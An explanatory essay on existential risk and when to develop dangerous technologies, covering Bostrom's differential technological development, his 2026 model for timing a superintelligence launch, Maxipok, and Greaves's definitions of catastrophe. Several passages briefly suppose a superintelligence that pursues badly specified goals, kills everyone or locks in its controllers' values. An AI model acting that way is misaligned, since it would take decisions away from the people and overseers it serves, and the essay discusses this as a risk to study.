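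These are decent reasons for believing in a time of perils, but they create problems for a plan to wait. Delaying space settlement until people know what is valuable would also delay one of the protections. Holding back dangerous research would leave the dangerous discoveries still to come. A civilization that pauses first will need some other source of safety, such as very good institutions for preventing war and misuse.

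Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad but agrees that the problem is serious. He writes that existential risks seem to be multiplying, that humanity's long-run prospects are bad without a real game-changer, and that dealing with one particular risk would not be enough.

Faster economic growth might help reduce risk by shortening the time civilization spends in a dangerous state. Suppose that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and that civilization has to pass through a hazardous period that takes a hundred years at the present pace, with a risk of 0.1% a year. The total risk over that period is 9.5%. If growth doubles in speed, the period lasts fifty years and the total risk falls to 4.9%.

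Moving faster through a risky period may not be safer if haste makes the steps more dangerous. Suppose the period ends in a transition with a 10% risk. The overall chance of survival is about 81% at the slower pace and about 86% at the faster one, provided that rushing doesn't make the transition riskier. If rushing raises the transition's risk above about 14%, the slower pace is safer.

Safety research also has to work fast enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a growth model that touches on this question. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that the model's long-run results depend mainly on the assumptions that research into safety technologies reduces risk exponentially and that it does so at a fast rate. The commenter thought that population growth mattered much less, but had not checked.

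Exponential progress makes permanent safety possible, but the chance of surviving depends on how fast the risk falls. If a yearly risk of 0.1% halves every 50 years, the total risk over all future time is about 7%. If it halves every 500 years, the total is 51%. Whether real safety research reduces risk exponentially is an empirical question. Some risks, such as smallpox in the wild, have gone away for good after a finite effort, while others return whenever someone invents a new weapon.

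### Changing the order of technologies

Even if people can't stop a dangerous technology, they may be able to develop protections against it first. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that someone would probably break a ban on a commercially attractive technology, and that a single violation could be fatal if the technology were, say, a robot the size of a bacterium that copies itself and eats the biosphere. But governments and funders can influence how fast different technologies develop, so he proposed that they slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect people. He called this differential technological development.

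In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of new biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences to be ready before many independent powers acquired the means of attack. The world could still end up with the same amount of technology by the same date, but it would spend less time vulnerable between the arrival of a weapon and the defence against it.

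Anders Sandberg traces a possible precedent for the idea to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities to make aggression impractical. Bostrom kept the principle in his later work, and *Differential technological development*, an introduction compiled from existing writings, quotes his 2019 version. More recently, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced a paper on when and how governments and others could apply the principle. One difficulty is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom called a technology neutral for security if it helped both equally, but he made an exception when a country he regarded as responsible got it first.

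His most striking application was to superintelligence, which he wanted early. It had its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face them at some point whatever they did. Superintelligence could advise on policy and would speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he saw was if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading (copying human minds into computers), which nanotechnology would make much easier.

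To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that superintelligence carries a 30% risk whenever it comes, and that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk, but only 2% if a superintelligence is there to help.

- With superintelligence first, the chance of surviving both is 0.70 × 0.98, or 69%.
- With nanotechnology first, it is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%.

The superintelligence in this example is the more dangerous invention, and it should still come first.

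The case for developing superintelligence first assumes that its risk is the same whenever it arrives. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom questioned that assumption. He noted that people had only recently recognised the problem of controlling such a machine, and that several decades of further work could make its creation much safer. Prejudice might also recede and countries might learn to cooperate better. If the extra time cut the risk from 30% to 10% in the example, developing nanotechnology first would give a 72% chance (0.80 × 0.90) of avoiding existential catastrophe, making it the better order. Any other danger during those decades would count against waiting, but at Stern's rate thirty years would reduce the total by only about 3%.

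Between 2002 and 2014, Bostrom moved from recommending early superintelligence to a more conditional position. He kept the principle of putting protective technologies first, but superintelligence is much harder to classify as one of them.

### The rocket

In 2013 Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in flight. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time, until wind and weather destroy it, and it can travel through space for a very long time. In mid-air, though, its engines are burning fuel that will soon run out. The pilot could burn just enough fuel to hover, which would in one sense be more sustainable, but the rocket would crash when the tank was empty. It is better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

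In this analogy, the fuel is humanity's chance of survival. A state risk of 0.1% a year uses some of it up, and a pause that doesn't reduce the rate is like hovering. Bostrom concluded that people should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a condition they could stay in only for a while. He also thought the present condition would not last even if people wanted it to. The longer the period, the less likely technology is to stay in the narrow band between the minimum needed for survival and full maturity. Ten thousand years of deliberation at today's level of technology would be very unusual in history.

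The rocket analogy is limited because a pilot knows which way is up and engineers can calculate the best rate of burn, whereas Bostrom acknowledged that the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution.

Bostrom argued that humanity needs three things: technology, coordination, and insight into how to use its powers. Ideally it would have a great deal of each, but more of any one may not always be better, since the path may matter. To show how technology could run ahead of the other two, he imagined people drawing balls from an urn, each a new technology, without knowing what they will get. So far they have avoided a black ball, an easily made weapon of mass destruction with no effective defence. Nuclear weapons could have been one, but they need highly refined uranium or plutonium, which is rare and expensive to make. If people keep drawing before they can coordinate, they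 may eventually draw a technology that any angry individual could use to end civilization.

Coordination can also come too early. A world government able to watch everyone might prevent the misuse of a black ball, but Bostrom warned that without safeguards it could become a permanent tyranny. In 2002 he had listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing as vigorously as possible, because it helps governments enforce rules. In the 2013 paper, the value of surveillance depends on what sort of institution controls it and whether people can still replace that institution.

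Someone unsure about values therefore has a fairly definite preference for insight and coordination to arrive before the power to make choices permanent. People need insight to recognise a good future, and coordination to stop one faction from imposing its own idea of one while everyone else is still thinking. In a footnote, Bostrom called for continued philosophical deliberation and for avoiding irrevocable mistakes in the meantime.

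The 2002 advice to build superintelligence early is hard to reconcile with this preference. A superintelligence might be the best source of insight people ever had, but it might also give whoever controlled it the power to settle the future at once. Bostrom originally counted only the insight and the protection against other risks. In the example with the constant 30% risk, putting superintelligence first raised the chance of survival from 56% to 69%. If building it early also locked in hastily chosen values, doing so would be worthwhile only if the resulting future kept at least 82% of the value that a slower and better prepared civilization would have achieved.

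Much would therefore depend on what the machine did. If it answered questions and left the decisions to people, they could use it to learn about their own values before committing to anything. If it acted on goals its builders had given it, people might be committed to those goals from the day it was switched on.

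## People alive now and the case for speed

Many of the waits discussed so far would outlast everyone now alive. Total utilitarians can accept this because people living today are a tiny share of everyone who could ever live, but on a person-affecting view they are nearly everyone who counts. Bostrom examined the implications of this view in the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, and returned to them in 2026 with a much more detailed model.

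### What extinction costs the living

In the 2003 paper, a person-affecting utilitarian has obligations mainly to people who exist and people who will come to exist. In practice, the second group can be almost entirely ignored because, as Parfit argued, large choices change who is born. Bostrom names one exception, fetuses and fertilized eggs that will become people. On this view, extinction is bad only because of its effect on lives already under way.

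Suppose first that nobody now alive will survive long enough to benefit from space settlement. Sudden extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 2.4 billion years, equivalent to 60 million people each getting 40 more years. Bostrom placed a disaster of this size in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should regard extinction as one very important problem among others and work on whichever they are best placed to help with.

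Bostrom then questioned the assumption that no living person will benefit. Medicine might learn to stop ageing, or technology might suddenly accelerate. Sceptics often point to the poor record of technological forecasting, but he replied that if such forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be more than 99% sure that the breakthroughs won't come in time.

Whether a 1% chance matters depends on how good the result would be. A 1% chance of a thousand extra years of life would add an expected ten years per person, less than the 40 years already at stake, while a 1% chance of a billion subjective years would add ten million. Bostrom saw a reason to doubt that huge resources would do one person that much good, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no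 clear reason for their value to level off.

If the value of extra life doesn't level off, people alive now have an enormous stake in space settlement, but a catastrophe might kill everyone first, or they might die of old age before settlement happens. A total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh these two risks against each other, which Bostrom thought should lead to more emphasis on speed.

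### How much delay a safer start is worth

The formula for background risk can be used for this weighing if the annual death rate replaces the annual chance of catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% justifies a delay of ln(0.91 / 0.90) / 0.0075, or about a year and a half. For a total utilitarian who ignores background risk, the same cut would justify a delay of 11 million years.

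Even removing a 10% risk completely justifies a delay of only about 14 years.

The main assumption is that the awaited technology will greatly extend lives. If it didn't extend anyone's life, the people who died during the delay would have died anyway, and the living would lose little by waiting for a safer start. The calculation also assumes that everyone alive benefits as soon as the technology arrives, and that the death rate stays constant. Because today's people will die at a rising rate as they age, the formula is reasonable for a delay of a few years but underestimates deaths over several decades.

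The answer also depends on age. Bostrom puts the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at about 0.07% a year. At that rate, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% is worth a wait of almost 16 years. For someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, the same cut is worth a wait of less than three months.

### When a late success counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom had already noted in 2002 that delay could be disastrous for the interests of people alive now. His paper of that year listed four kinds of existential disaster. One was the "shriek", in which humanity reaches an advanced, posthuman stage but achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable, so identifying a shriek requires knowing what is desirable.

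Many people want very much not to die. Bostrom observed that someone could therefore argue that a desirable future contains as many as possible of the people alive now. On that definition, a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of those people would have died first. He allowed exceptions for a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

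He did not endorse the definition. He wrote that the "if" was "loaded with a profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is valuable, and left it unresolved. By the same definition, ten thousand years of deliberation would be an existential catastrophe even if it ended in complete agreement on the right values. So anyone who proposes to eliminate existential risk first and settle questions of value afterwards has already taken a side on one of them.

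### The 2026 model

*Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, briefly states that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who will otherwise die this century. Bostrom's 2026 working paper develops this point into a calculation about when to launch superintelligence. He rejects the common comparison between building such a machine and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone now alive is going to die. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without treatment.

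He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

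which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

A launch at 97% risk would still be a terrible choice if waiting a few years could make it much safer. The second model therefore allows the launch to happen at any time t. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and s the rate at which research reduces that risk. The best time to launch is

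t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. In words, people should wait as long as another year of research would save more expected life than the year's deaths would cost. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
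| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year makes some of these waits too short. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The rate comes from dividing one by 40 years, which would be right if people died at the same rate at every age, but most people alive today have a low chance of dying for several decades and then a high one. At a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for some ageing, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is nearly nine years instead of eight months. Bostrom advises readers of the forum version not to fixate on the specific numbers.

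Several refinements change the answer, but not its rough size. Someone who cares less about the distant future should wait longer, because a catastrophe would take away their near future, while most of the 1,400 years are far away. Someone who would refuse a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan should also wait longer. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the launch should come sooner.

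The most important refinement concerns when to pause. Bostrom assumes that safety researchers will learn fastest once they have a finished system to examine. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, after which progress slows. Almost half of the risk is gone after those sixteen months, and in many of the scenarios the best policy is to pause for exactly that long and then launch. In many cases it is also best to finish the system sooner than people otherwise would. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The conclusion depends on his guess about when safety research is most productive, for which he gives no data.

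The 2026 model makes the 2003 argument more definite and relies on weaker assumptions. The earlier argument required existing people to survive until humanity settled space, and the gain had to be astronomical for a small chance of it to dominate. The 2026 model requires only a medical breakthrough, and its gain of 1,400 years is modest beside billions of years. Bostrom doesn't withdraw his 2003 advice to utilitarians in the 2026 paper. He cites it in a note as the result for an "impersonal" perspective, which counts people who may never exist, and leaves the timing of superintelligence from that perspective to future work, which he says might never get done.

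### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had written that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he had also listed many ways a pause could go wrong, from secret programmes to a totalitarian system of enforcement, and only a few ways that calling for one might help.

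Readers who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attacked its assumptions about value. Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as whether their children will be happy and whether the world will go on. This objection is strong because it gives no weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but answered that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the analysis he had set aside. But people alive now have that wish, and a model of their interests that omits it probably overstates how much risk they should accept.

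Another commenter argued that the same reasoning implies every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a remote hope of immortality. The objection works better against the 2003 version, where a billion-year life makes even a tiny chance worth taking. In the 2026 model, the launch needs at least a 3% chance of success to beat the 40 years people already have, and an alchemist's elixir had nowhere near that chance of working.

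The simple model also has only two outcomes, long life for everyone or death for everyone. One commenter thought a third outcome, in which the few people who control the machine keep everyone else in permanent servitude, was typical of near misses. If that is worse than death, the 97% limit is too high. Another commenter pointed to a note in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the fraction of humanity that dies. With eight billion people, a launch that killed 97% of them and gave the rest 1,400 years would produce 336 billion years of life, slightly more than the 320 billion that humanity could expect without it. Almost nobody would call that an improvement. A rise in average life expectancy is a poor guide when the gains go to a few, but Bostrom's own discussion of fairness concentrates on the old, the sick and the poor, who have the least to lose from an early launch.

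Bostrom also told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what follows from each part separately.

### Centuries of deliberation

On the person-affecting view, a deliberation that postpones life-extending technology for two centuries loses nearly everything that matters, because everyone now alive will die before it ends, and no improvement in values can compensate them. Much less is lost if life extension comes first. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would reduce age-related decline by 90%. With that treatment, a fifty-year postponement of superintelligence would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

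Life extension of that kind would let most people alive today live through a deliberation of a century or so, but not one of ten thousand years. At the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 93% of them would still be alive after a century and 49% after a thousand years. After ten thousand years, about six million of the eight billion would be left. For more people to survive that long, medicine would also have to prevent most accidental deaths, or people would have to find a way to store copies of their minds. Still, existing people would lose less by waiting, since they would live for centuries in the meantime. They would miss only whatever settlement could add to an already long life.

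Someone unsure which view is right could multiply the stakes on each by its probability. The total view would then almost always win, even at 1% credence, because up to 10³⁸ lives per century are at stake on it. This assumes that a unit of value on one view equals a unit on the other, and nothing in either view shows that it does. Bostrom alludes to an alternative, the moral parliament, in which a person imagines giving each view delegates in proportion to its plausibility and letting them bargain.

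The bargain looks promising because the two sides care about different things. One reader reran Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, that sacrifice lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years and cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. A total utilitarian would accept a delay of over 100 million years for the same gain in safety. In return for the longer wait, the delegates for the living could ask for speed wherever it doesn't reduce safety, and for generous spending on research into ageing. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would lengthen the best wait for existing people, though he thought cryonics faces formidable social obstacles and progress against ageing has been slow.

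The delegates would also need to agree on how the wait ends. Bostrom notes that people can keep putting off a launch, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. Even if each person's preferences are consistent over time, those in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few more decades, by which time a new group with the same reason will have replaced them. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single world authority might wait indefinitely.

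The bargain is hardest to strike if only superintelligence can extend people's lives soon enough. Existing people would then need it before the deliberation, while anyone worried about locking in the wrong values would want it afterwards. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by Binder (2021), adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Selfish people could decide to launch a safer system when they would otherwise have waited. A possible compromise is to use limited AI systems for medical research while holding back the more powerful ones. Bostrom accepts that this might work, but he expects it to be slow because of clinical trials and the time needed to treat billions of people.

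## Maxipok and what counts as an OK outcome

The calculations about delay weigh lost time against the chance of survival, as if every surviving civilization would do equally well. Maxipok requires more than survival, because a civilization can last for billions of years and still lose nearly everything worth having.

### The rule

In 2002 Bostrom advised people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome". He defined an okay outcome as any that avoids existential disaster. When he restated the rule in 2013, he wrote "catastrophe" instead of "disaster" and described the concern as "impersonal". The 2013 wording is therefore not advice for someone who takes a person-affecting view.

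Both papers call Maxipok a rule of thumb, because there are moral goals besides preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom meant it to help set priorities. He thought altruists tend to drift towards projects that mainly make them feel good, and that work on existential risk offers little of that feeling because the risks do not yet make anyone suffer.

Maxipok's status as a rule of thumb matters when it conflicts with other goals. Suppose one policy has a 90.00% chance of an OK outcome but involves a genocide, while another has an 89.99% chance and harms nobody. Someone who applied Maxipok strictly would choose the policy with the genocide. Bostrom can reject that choice because he does not claim that the rule is absolute, but in the passages where he states it, he does not explain how to weigh it against other goals.

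*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving genocide out of the category of existential risk. It objects to his remark that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It also argues that people who commit genocide want to permanently change what it is to be human, and so threaten everyone. Bostrom's definition covers a regime that made such a permanent change worldwide, but not the genocides that have happened. A strict follower of Maxipok would care about preventing another genocide only as far as it affected humanity's long-term prospects.

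### Why not maximin

Maximin, which a cautious person might prefer to maxipok, is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejects it because nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. Physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state. If that happened in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, a bubble of destruction could reach the Earth at any moment. Every action therefore has the same worst case, which is that everyone dies almost at once. The best action in that case is whatever is most enjoyable in the meantime, so maximin implies that "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

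Even if we ignore the bubble, maximin fails because it takes no account of how likely the worst case is. Suppose that a year of safety work cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 5%, while a year of parties leaves it at 20%. The worst case is extinction either way, and the partygoers will have had a better year, so maximin favours the parties. Maxipok favours the safety work, because it raises the chance of avoiding extinction from 80% to 95%.

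The political philosopher John Rawls also used the word "maximin" for a principle of justice, that society should do as well as possible by its worst-off classes. Bostrom notes that his own criticism of maximin does not necessarily affect Rawls's principle.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom called Maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that accepts anything good enough instead of looking for the best. Maxipok maximizes the probability of an OK outcome but sorts outcomes only into OK and not OK, so its advice depends on which outcomes count as OK. Whether it is enough to aim for an OK outcome is a separate question.

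### Two ways of sorting the failures

Bostrom classified the failures twice. The names in his 2002 classification come partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. For example, a terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it starts to kill.
- In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman, which for Bostrom means having much greater abilities and much longer lives. After a collapse, for instance, there might be too little easily mined coal and oil left to rebuild industry.
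- In a shriek, as already mentioned, the posthuman future is a very narrow one. One uploaded human mind might make itself vastly more intelligent, take power and stop anyone else from uploading.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Competition might drive them out, or hostile aliens with better technology might slowly conquer it.

In 2013 he replaced the posthuman stage with technological maturity, and sorted the failures by whether humanity reaches it and in what condition.

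| 2013 class | What happens | Example | 2002 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Intelligent life ends before technological maturity | An asteroid kills everyone | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilization keeps collapsing and recovering without getting any further | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity but loses most of the possible value for good | Machines without consciousness replace people | Shriek, or whimper if a good start was bound to decay |
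| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them | Hostile aliens attack | Whimper |

The match is not exact, because a bang has to be sudden and the 2013 class of extinction also includes a slow dying out. Both lists sort outcomes rather than causes, so one cause can appear in several classes. A badly programmed superintelligence could cause a bang if it killed everyone by turning the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. It could cause a shriek if it imposed faulty goals on a posthuman world. A world government would cause a crunch if it stopped all technological progress, or a shriek if it had mature technology but allowed only one narrow way of life.

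Bostrom says that the 2013 definitions of extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. But calling stagnation a catastrophe also requires a value judgement. If humanity chose to live in comfortable villages, and did so contentedly for a billion years, this would be permanent stagnation by Bostrom's definition, and Maxipok would count it as a failure alongside extinction. His reason is that mature technology could support "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". He adds that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

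*Endgame Philosophy* objects that this makes glorious posthuman futures obligatory instead of merely possible, which is a fair description of the rule. Bostrom does say that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, since it might prevent a worse one, but he treats such cases as exceptions. Someone who thinks a billion years of village life would be a success has a reason to reject Maxipok, or at least to change which outcomes it counts as existential catastrophes.

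By the same definition, a long reflection that never ended would be stagnation, but a pause of ten thousand years, or even a million, would not be if humanity later reached maturity.

### Values settled too early

Several of the shrieks in the 2002 paper happen because somebody's values become permanent. Bostrom imagines a stable, intolerant world government whose mistaken religious or ethical convictions lead it to allow only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group could set up such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The group might be entirely sincere, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe because so much would be lost and nobody could undo it.

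Good intentions and broad agreement do not remove existential risk. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future, and he supposed that everyone agrees on the wish. There is no technical risk, but humanity still faces a potentially serious existential risk because it could choose a future that looks like the best of all and is in fact dismal. His examples of flawed realization show how this could happen. A civilization might create vast numbers of very happy minds but leave out some other crucial ingredient, or it might fill the universe with productive machines that experience nothing.

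For Bostrom, a flawed realization is irremediable and achieves only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible. A civilization that locked in a slightly mistaken view of art, and lost 2% of the possible value as a result, would still have an OK outcome. Under Maxipok, people need values good enough to avoid losing most of the possible value, which is much easier than getting everything right.

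### Values left to competition

Bostrom doubted that settling nothing is the safe course because of the evolutionary whimper. He set it out in an appendix to the 2002 paper as an eleven-step argument, which he called a suggestive narrative and not a proof.

Biological evolution in humans is slow because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploaded minds and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources, and they could also redesign themselves in anticipation of competition. Evolution among them could therefore be very fast, and it would favour whatever was most productive. People value many things that may not be productive, such as play, art and friendship. Bostrom calls those who spend resources on such things hobbyists. Play presumably evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, but the useful activities of the future may not be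 ones we would value, and the minds doing them may not be conscious.

Suppose that hobbyists start with half of all resources and spend a tenth of their income on hobbies, so their holdings shrink by a tenth relative to everyone else's in each round of competition. After ten rounds they own 26%, and after fifty about 0.5%. Fifty human generations would take at least 750 years, but if software minds needed a month per round, the same change would take about four years.

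The hobbyists' fate then depends on property rights. If the law protected property perfectly, even across cosmic distances, they would keep what they had, and only their share of the total would shrink. Bostrom thinks whether this counts as a whimper depends on how much potential is lost. If rivals could take their property, the hobbyists would eventually die out.

Society could protect the hobbyists with a tax. In the example, a tax of one tenth on what the non-hobbyists reinvest would cancel their advantage. But if one society imposed the tax and its neighbour did not, the neighbour would outgrow it, and the hobbyists would still lose. Bostrom concludes that the only way to avoid the whimper may be a singleton, his term for a single independent agent at the highest level of organization. His companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that under certain conditions the only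 remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed.

The argument has gaps. A hobbyist who cared about the distant future could reinvest everything now, compete on equal terms and enjoy the hobbies later. This would work only if competition eventually slowed down and the hobbyist still wanted the same things by then. It is also unknown whether the most productive minds would have so little in common with us. If curiosity and cooperation were the best strategies, competition would preserve some of what people value.

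If the argument is right, though, waiting without any agreement is dangerous, because people may be unable to stop such a process once it has begun. The same applies to a race to settle space in which the winners are those who spend everything on launching more probes. People might have to prevent such races from starting, and so decide some things before they know what they ultimately want.

A singleton that prevents the whimper could also become the intolerant world government that causes a shriek. Bostrom answers that many different groups could live under a singleton, whether it is a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. It could enforce a few limits on competition and leave other questions to later generations. But somebody would still have to decide which hobbies deserve protection, which is already a decision about what is valuable.

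### Settling now or waiting: an example

Humanity can fail by settling its values too early or by never settling them. Suppose it can either make its present values permanent or wait and deliberate. If it settles now, it has a 99% chance of survival and a 50% chance that the chosen values are good enough to avoid a flawed realization, so the chance of an OK outcome is 0.99 × 0.50, or 49.5%. If it waits, the chance of survival falls to 90% but the chance that its values are good enough rises to 80%, so the chance of an OK outcome is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%.

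Maxipok implies that humanity should wait, even though waiting makes extinction ten times as likely. Someone who considered only extinction would choose not to wait.

The table gives the point at which each figure, changed on its own, makes it better to settle now.

| Figure | In the example | Settling now is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the wait | 90% | below 62% |
| Chance that deliberation leads to acceptable values | 80% | below 55% |
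| Chance that present values are acceptable | 50% | above 73% |
| Chance that competition erodes what people value during the wait | 0% | above 31% |
| Share of mistaken settlements that later generations can correct | 0% | above 71% |

Making it safer to settle now is not enough to reverse the result, because even with a 100% chance of survival, settling now would give only a 50% chance of an OK outcome. But waiting is no longer better if deliberation does little to improve people's values. The last row applies to settlements in both branches, and it favours settling early because that branch has more mistakes to correct. However, a settlement that later generations can easily correct is hardly a settlement, and if every choice were like that, there would be little reason to pause before choosing.

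If the example includes a yearly background risk r and waiting adds no other danger, the earlier formula implies that an improvement from 50% to 80% justifies waiting for up to ln(0.80 / 0.50) / r years. This is 470 years at the Stern Review's 0.1% and 47,000 years at 1 in 100,000. A ten-thousand-year reflection would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were below about 1 in 21,000.

### Judging outcomes without knowing what is desirable

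The chances of survival in the example concern events that someone could observe, but it is much harder to say what would make values acceptable. Bostrom admitted this difficulty in 2002 when he discussed shrieks.

Bostrom thought some scenarios would count as shrieks under most reasonable interpretations. In 2013 he gave the example of a small human population scraping a miserable living in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that nobody uses. People can use maxipok to steer away from futures like that without further moral inquiry.

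Other cases are disputed. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that if helping suffering wild animals is an important value, a technologically mature civilization that failed to help them could be a flawed realization. Two people could agree on every fact about such a civilization, including how happy its citizens were, and still disagree about whether it was an OK outcome.

Bostrom's answer in 2013 was to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. A future counts as an existential risk if people can reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if they know exactly what it would contain. The 50% in the example can then represent people's confidence in the moral theories that imply their present values are acceptable. The 80% is more difficult, because it is a prediction that later people will choose well by a standard nobody has yet identified. Their satisfaction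 would not confirm it, since a society that had gradually argued itself into a mistake would be satisfied too.

The comparison doesn't require knowing the exact chance of acceptable values. In the example, waiting is better whenever deliberation multiplies that chance by more than 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. If the chance were only 5% now and 8% later, humanity would have a 4.95% chance of an OK outcome by settling now and a 7.2% chance by waiting, so it should still wait. People can therefore use Maxipok without knowing what is desirable, as long as they have reason to think that deliberation improves the odds by a larger factor than the wait worsens them. People who disagree about waiting mainly need to discuss whether it does.

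### "Drastic", "potential" and "permanent"

What counts as an OK outcome also depends on the wording of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines several possible meanings. She argues for defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where immediate and painless extinction would be a loss of 100%. She accepts that "a large fraction" is vague, and says that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. "Drastic" in Bostrom's definition is vague in the same way.

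Maxipok can give opposite advice depending on what share of the possible value people require for an outcome to count as OK. Suppose that values can be good, poor or hopeless, and that poor values lead to a future with 30% of the possible value.

| | Good | Poor | Hopeless | OK if losing over half is a catastrophe | OK if losing over 90% is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle now (99% survival) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 49.5% | 89.1% |
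| Wait (90% survival) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 72% | 85.5% |

With the 50% threshold, humanity should wait, as before. With the 90% threshold, the poor future passes, so deliberation can achieve less, and the extra risk of extinction makes it better to settle now. In 2013, Bostrom described flawed realization as humanity achieving "but a small part" of the possible value, without specifying which threshold he meant.

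"Potential" is just as hard to define. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible, but then hardly anything would destroy it. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has only a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. The best future would still be possible, so by this definition the takeover would not be a catastrophe.

Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects this too, because many catastrophes happen when people do not act well. A definition based on the best possible course therefore excludes the dictatorships it is supposed to cover. She concludes that potential is best understood as ordinary expected value. The takeover is then a catastrophe because it makes a terrible future far more likely.

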